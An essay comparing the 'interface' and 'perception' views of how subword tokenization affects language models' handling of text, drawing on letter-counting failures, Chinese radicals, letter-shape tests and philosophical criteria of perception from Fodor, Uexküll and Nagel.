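Defenders of the interface view and the perception view agree that a reader can look at the letters again and a subword model can't. They disagree about what follows, and each argument has a weak step that is easier to spot in a numbered list.

### The argument that tokens are only an interface

The interface view draws a conclusion from two observations.

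1. The failures appear only where letters matter.
2. The failures shrink when the model receives the letters.
3. So the failures show nothing about how well the model understands text.

Most known failures involve letters, digits or sounds. But text-davinci-003 wrote about curry when someone asked it about "TheNitrome", and that question was about a company rather than a spelling. Neglected tokens like this one are rare, so one could dismiss them as a fault in a few rows of the embedding table.

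Evidence from Chinese is harder to dismiss as an artifact. Many Chinese characters contain a semantic radical, a part that hints at the meaning. The characters for river (河) and oil (油) both have the water radical, and in UTF-8 both start with the bytes 230 and 178. *Tokenization Changes Meaning in Large Language Models* (Haslett, 2025) explains that characters with the same radical tend to share their first one or two bytes, and therefore often their first token. Haslett questioned GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 about such characters and concluded that tokenization affects meaning as well as spelling. The radical is still part of the written form, so the interface view can be kept if it is narrowed to the claim that failures appear where something inside a token matters.

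The failures shrink when the model receives the letters, but they often don't disappear. When it had to answer immediately, GPT-4o mini still miscounted about half of the short strings with fully separated letters, and small byte-level models make many errors on CUTE.

A failure with an outside cause doesn't prove that the ability is there. A student whose pen breaks during an exam may or may not know the subject. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) separate performance, meaning how well a system does on a test, from competence, meaning its capacity to do well under ideal conditions. They call it "auxiliary oversight" to assume that a failed test always shows a lack of competence, and they describe three things that can hide an ability in a language model.

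| What hides the ability | Example from Millière and Rathkopf | Counterpart in letter tasks |
|---|---|---|
| An extra demand in the task | Models often do worse when they have to say which of two sentences is grammatical than when researchers compare the probabilities of the two | Having to count letter positions in a puzzle about something else |
| Too little computation | Models solve more problems when they write out their steps | Giving a letter count at once |
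| Interference inside the network | Memorized answers disrupt a general method of addition that the model has already learned | A count that probes can read in the early layers but that doesn't reach the answer |

One of their cases concerns letter puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Webb and colleagues found in 2023 that language models did at least as well as the average person on these puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell then reordered the alphabet and found that the models did worse. They took this as evidence that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group replied that the new version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without running a program. People have to keep track of positions too, but they can look back at the printed alphabet.

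Millière and Rathkopf think the counting could explain the drop. This defence works only if the extra demand is independent of the ability being tested. Counting positions is independent of reasoning by analogy but not of counting letters. So when a model says "strawberry" has two r's, the error is poor evidence about its understanding of fruit but good evidence about how it handles spelling when it answers immediately. The interface view's conclusion is too broad because it covers both.

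Tokenization could also be used to excuse every failure. To guard against this, researchers can change how the text is tokenized and see whether performance recovers. Zhang, Cao and You did this by separating the letters, and performance on short strings recovered greatly when the model also wrote out its steps.

Researchers should apply the same standard to people. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses "anthropofabulation", the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term for judging other minds against an inflated view of human ability. Nobody concludes that a reader who misses the t in "the" can't spell the word. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that lists tokenization among the influences on performance, also warns against the opposite mistake of reading human traits into a model too easily.

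### Seeing, memorizing and zooming

Long's essay, *LLMs Can't See Pixels or Characters*, led to a lengthy discussion of whether a model that knows a spelling is any worse off than someone who sees it. As evidence that models depend on memory for spellings, Long cited ChatGPT's failure to spell "riedenheit", a fragment of German words that is a single token in GPT-4o's vocabulary.

A commenter objected that ChatGPT might have taken the string for a misspelled word. In one attempt, ChatGPT did spell "Zufriedenheit" (contentment) instead. Without the quotation marks, it spelled the string correctly, but the string had then become three more common tokens. ChatGPT also spelled the string correctly when asked whether it could spell it letter by letter, even though the string should still have been a single token. So the model had apparently stored the spelling but used it only for some wordings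 of the question.

Writing the fragment backwards was harder for ChatGPT, and Long suspected this was because the training text contains many spelled-out words but few reversed ones. Another commenter got GPT-3.5-turbo to reverse the fragment by giving it seven steps, including thinking of longer words that contain the fragment, numbering its letters and listing them in reverse order. GPT-3.5-turbo has an older tokenizer that may split the string differently, so this isn't quite the same test, but it does show how much a model can do with stored spellings if someone else plans the steps.

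Long is right about memory, but his claim distinguishes models from people who read a word, not from people who hear it. One participant thought the strawberry error surprises people because they imagine the model reads, when it is more like a listener. This listener would have to know tens of thousands of syllables and hear the same word differently depending on the spaces and quotation marks around it.

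The comparison with a person born blind who gains sight was a reply to a proposal to give the model single-letter tokens whenever it needed them. The comparison probably overstates the problem, because single-letter tokens appear throughout training, in initials and in words spelled with spaces. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) argues that models can handle text split in ways their tokenizer wouldn't split it.

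Even when models handle letters, they don't read them as a person would, because they mainly use letters to rebuild familiar words. The person who made the comparison also pointed out that, beyond knowing the letter e, a model needs to know which letters each token in its vocabulary contains, and know this well enough to generalize from it.

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, could already enlarge parts of an image, and a commenter suggested a similar zoom tool for text. The model would call a function on "strawberry" and get back ten single-letter tokens to count. This would work for counting, but critics raised two problems.

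A model must first detect that it needs the tool. In the "seventeen" video, ChatGPT's voice mode could have passed the question to a stronger model but didn't.

The other objection is that many perceptual tasks have no single spot to enlarge. One participant gave the example of the video game Pokémon, in which Claude had trouble noticing which trees a player can cut down. No single pixel makes a tree look cuttable, so a model has no obvious place to zoom in. Rhyme is similar, because the sound of a word isn't located in any one letter.

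A defender of the tool replied that his own perception also works mostly with larger units, and that he attends to letters or small details only when he needs them. He thought a well-integrated zoom would be much like human attention. The two participants were partly talking about different problems. A zoom tool can supply information that the tokenizer removed, such as the letters of a word, but it can't teach a model to recognize a pattern spread across an image or a language. Models don't always need a tool for that, since they have learned a good deal about rhyme from text alone, so the objection shows a limit of tools rather than of tokens.

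### The argument that tokens make perception unhuman

The perception view goes from what a system receives to how it perceives.

1. A system's units of input fix what it can notice without inference.
2. Tokens are unlike any unit that people use.
3. So language models take in text in an unhuman way.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) give one of the strongest statements of this view in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They divide human judgment into seven stages and match each one to a stage in a language model. At one stage, people organize what they sense into objects, agents and intentions. The matching stage in the model is tokenization, which only turns strings into numbers. They write that a tokenizer might split "therapist" into "the" and "rapist", and they call such errors structural, "not superficial". They also mention that a bad split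 can obscure prefixes and suffixes that signal negation.

The "therapist" example doesn't include a model that misunderstood the word. Tokenizers often split words in odd places, and models usually handle this because their early layers join the pieces of most words.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues compare mismatched stages, setting the result of human perceptual processing against a model's input before any of its layers have run. The comparable point in a person would be the pattern of light on the retina, which contains no objects or intentions either. If human perception includes the processing that turns light into words, a fair comparison has to include the layers that turn tokens into words. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) has a similar mismatch when it contrasts people, who read for meaning, with models, which process token numbers. It compares the result of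 human reading with the first step of a model's processing.

The claim that input units limit what a system can notice is sounder, and its best support comes from the shapes of letters. Zimmerman's group at the University of Vermont calls the shape and sound of a word its "supradiegetic" information, as opposed to its meaning and use. In *A Blind Spot for Large Language Models*, Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT the cuneiform signs for the names of a Sumerian king and a goddess, then the same names without their opening signs. ChatGPT's descriptions hardly changed, and it seemed to be describing the signs the researchers had removed.

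They also gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 a list of 14 strings, such as RADAR, DARAD and OHIO, and asked which were palindromes and which would be symmetrical on paper if folded along a horizontal or vertical line. They later asked GPT-4 again, after discussing the shapes of digits with it. Checking the published answers against plain capital letters gives these numbers of correct answers:

| Question | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | GPT-4 after the discussion |
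|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a palindrome? | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| Do the top and bottom halves match? | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Do the left and right halves match? | 10 | 10 | 6 |

Guessing would get about seven right. The test is small, six of the strings are single letters, and both models are old. Still, the two kinds of question require different information. A byte-level model would have everything it needs to recognize a palindrome, but it wouldn't have the letters' shapes, because the code for a letter doesn't describe what the letter looks like. Long makes the same point in a footnote, suggesting that one ask a character-level model to count the strokes in the Chinese character 罐.

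So the input limits what a text model can notice directly, and replacing tokens with letters would remove only part of that limit. But the limit doesn't determine what a model can learn. In the companion paper *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer*, Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues (2024) note that someone can describe the letter c to a model as a circle with a piece missing on the right. They see no obvious reason why such descriptions couldn't become arbitrarily good substitutes for direct access.

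The phrase "without inference" is harder to apply. Claude 3.5 Haiku's measurement of line length could count as inference, because the model adds up learned token lengths. By that standard, human vision also involves a lot of inference, since the brain works out depth and distance from flat images on the retina. The perception view therefore needs an independent way to distinguish perception from inference.

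Tokens have some human parallels, since people group letters into words and sounds into syllables. Tokens are stranger in that changing a space or a capital letter can replace one token with others that share nothing with it in the input.

### What counts as perceiving

The philosopher Jerry Fodor offered one possible criterion, that perceptual systems are "informationally encapsulated", meaning that they use much less information than the whole organism has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* gives the Müller-Lyer illusion as the classic example. Its two lines still look unequal to someone who has just measured them and found them the same length.

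ChatGPT's insistence on two r's after a user had counted three only weakly resembles a person's response to a visual illusion. A person who has measured the lines with a ruler says that they look unequal but are equal, so the appearance differs from the judgment. ChatGPT gave only a judgment, which was wrong, and it could have been staying consistent with its earlier answer. To find something like an appearance, researchers would have to tell a model the correct count and check whether its early layers still represented the wrong one.

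The tokenizer passes Fodor's test of resistance to knowledge, because nothing in a conversation can change how it splits a string. But a keyboard also passes and perceives nothing, so passing the test can't be enough for perception.

The characters "@@", which disrupt Claude's measurement of a line, are a better candidate. If someone told the model that "@@" doesn't mark the start of a line, and it could repeat this correctly but still measured from the wrong place, the error would be close to the human illusion. It would also have little to do with tokenization, because it comes from what attention heads have learned about program code.

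Fodor's criterion also depends on how long the system has to learn. McCauley and Henrich (2006), in *Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer Illusion*, reply to him with the idea of "diachronic penetrability". Knowing about the illusion may not change how the lines look today, but experience can shape the visual system over time. Similarly, further training changes a language model's parameters, but an explanation in the prompt does not. Spelling practice made the subword Olmo 3 better with letters, so training could correct at least part of that weakness.

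The biologist Jakob von Uexküll offers a different criterion by asking what an animal can detect. A female tick waits on a twig until she smells butyric acid from a mammal's skin, then drops. She can tell from the warmth whether she has landed on an animal. In *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (1934), Uexküll calls everything an animal perceives its perception world and everything it does its effect world. Together they form its Umwelt, or environment, which for the tick excludes the rest of the forest.

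Uexküll's idea favors the perception view if we apply it only to the input. A subword model's perception world contains a sequence of tokens but not the letters inside them. It can include a leading space, because the space changes the token. However, this means that models whose tokenizers split the same text differently have different perception worlds.

The effect world matters too, because a model can add letters to its own input by spelling out a word. A person does something comparable when they write down a word they have heard, but the tick has no such way to add to what she senses.

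Uexküll's criterion also leaves open what counts as detecting something. If a system detects whatever it can reliably respond to, then Claude 3.5 Haiku detects line widths, and a model that has learned its tokens' spellings well detects letters. If only the raw input counts, neither model detects these things, and by the same standard a person doesn't detect words, because only light reaches the eye.

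Thomas Nagel argued in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974) that a scientist could know exactly how bats find insects by echo and still not know what it is like for the bat. Zimmerman's group cites Nagel when it asks what it is like for ChatGPT to encounter a prompt. Letter counts, probes and retraining can't answer that, because they test what information a model has and what it does with it. Miscounting letters is no evidence that a model has a strange experience of text, or any experience.

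### Three difficult cases

Cases in which the letters in the input and the ability to use them come apart are a good test of both views.

| Case | Letters in the input? | Good at spelling and counting letters? |
|---|---|---|
| A subword model that recites every spelling perfectly | No | Yes |
| A byte-level model that still miscounts | Yes | No |
| A person who knows a language only by ear | No | No |

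Suppose a subword model could recite the spelling of every token, forwards and backwards, and never miscounted letters. On the interface view, nothing would be left to explain, but defenders of the perception view would still say that the model recalls letters instead of receiving them. They could no longer cite errors such as miscounting the r's in "strawberry", so they would have to find a difference inside the network or on some other task.

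A model that spells perfectly but takes in text in an unhuman way may never exist. Zimmerman and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Lee and Lim, who found that larger models and more data didn't fix the weakness in spelling. Later results are more encouraging. Olmo 3, for example, improved after practice. But the argument only requires that such a model be possible, because if perfect spelling is compatible with an unhuman way of taking in text, bad spelling can't be what makes it unhuman.

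The byte-level model is a problem for both views. It receives every letter, so its errors don't come from hidden letters or strange input units. Small models of this kind already exist. Their errors depend on how much training they have had and on the units their middle layers use, and neither view originally included such an explanation.

A person who knows a language only by ear, like the adults in Portugal who had never learned to read, can't say how many r's a word has in writing. She still understands the language, and she perceives it in a fully human way. This case supports the interface view's claim that a model can understand language without seeing letters. It also means that the absence of letters alone can't make a model's perception unhuman. A defender of the perception view has to point to something that distinguishes tokens from speech, such as the way a space changes the tokens.

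### Different input, different processing, different mind

The claim that models take in text in an unhuman way can mean that they receive different input from humans, that they process it differently, or that they have a different kind of mind. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

A difference in input is certain. Anyone can run the tokenizer and see that the letters are missing from what it passes on.

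Showing a difference in processing requires studying the network, and the difference may have nothing to do with tokens. Claude 3.5 Haiku's way of adding numbers is one example, and a post quoted in the discussion of Long's essay describes another. A person takes much longer to read a book than a street sign, and can spend that time thinking, asking questions and turning back to earlier pages. A transformer also does more computation on a longer text, but in parallel. Any step that depends on an earlier result has to happen in a later layer or at a later token. This seems less human than any way of splitting words, and it would also be true of a transformer that read single letters.

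*State over Tokens* (2025) argues that a person reads a model's written reasoning steps as English, while the model uses the same tokens as a stored state from which it calculates the next token. The paper considers this difference new in human experience. Spelling out a word is a mild case, because the letters mean the same to the reader as to the program that counts them. People also store intermediate results on paper when they do long multiplication. The larger difference is that a model may use its written steps in ways a reader can't discover from the text.

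Unusual processing doesn't show a lack of ability either. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a model lacks real competence whenever its method differs from the human one. They judge competence by how general the method is. A model that relies on a huge table of memorized sums isn't competent at addition, because it can't handle new sums, but one with an unfamiliar procedure that works on any numbers could be. By this standard, a model that has learned only the answer for "strawberry" fails, and one that can recall any spelling and count from it passes, even though neither receives letters.

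Explaining the errors removes one reason to doubt that the model understands text, but positive evidence of understanding has to come from other tasks. Proponents of the interface view go wrong when they treat the explanation itself as that evidence. It is also a mistake to infer a difference in processing, and sometimes in mind, from a difference in input, as the perception view does at times. Quattrociocchi and colleagues have other arguments for their broader thesis that don't depend on tokens, including models' lack of bodies and social surroundings.

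Zimmerman's group leaves the question of mind open. In people, the senses and thought are closely interwoven, and nobody knows whether a human-like mind requires this or human minds just happened to evolve that way. If it is required, switching from tokens to letters would help very little, because a text-only model that reads letters still can't see or hear them.
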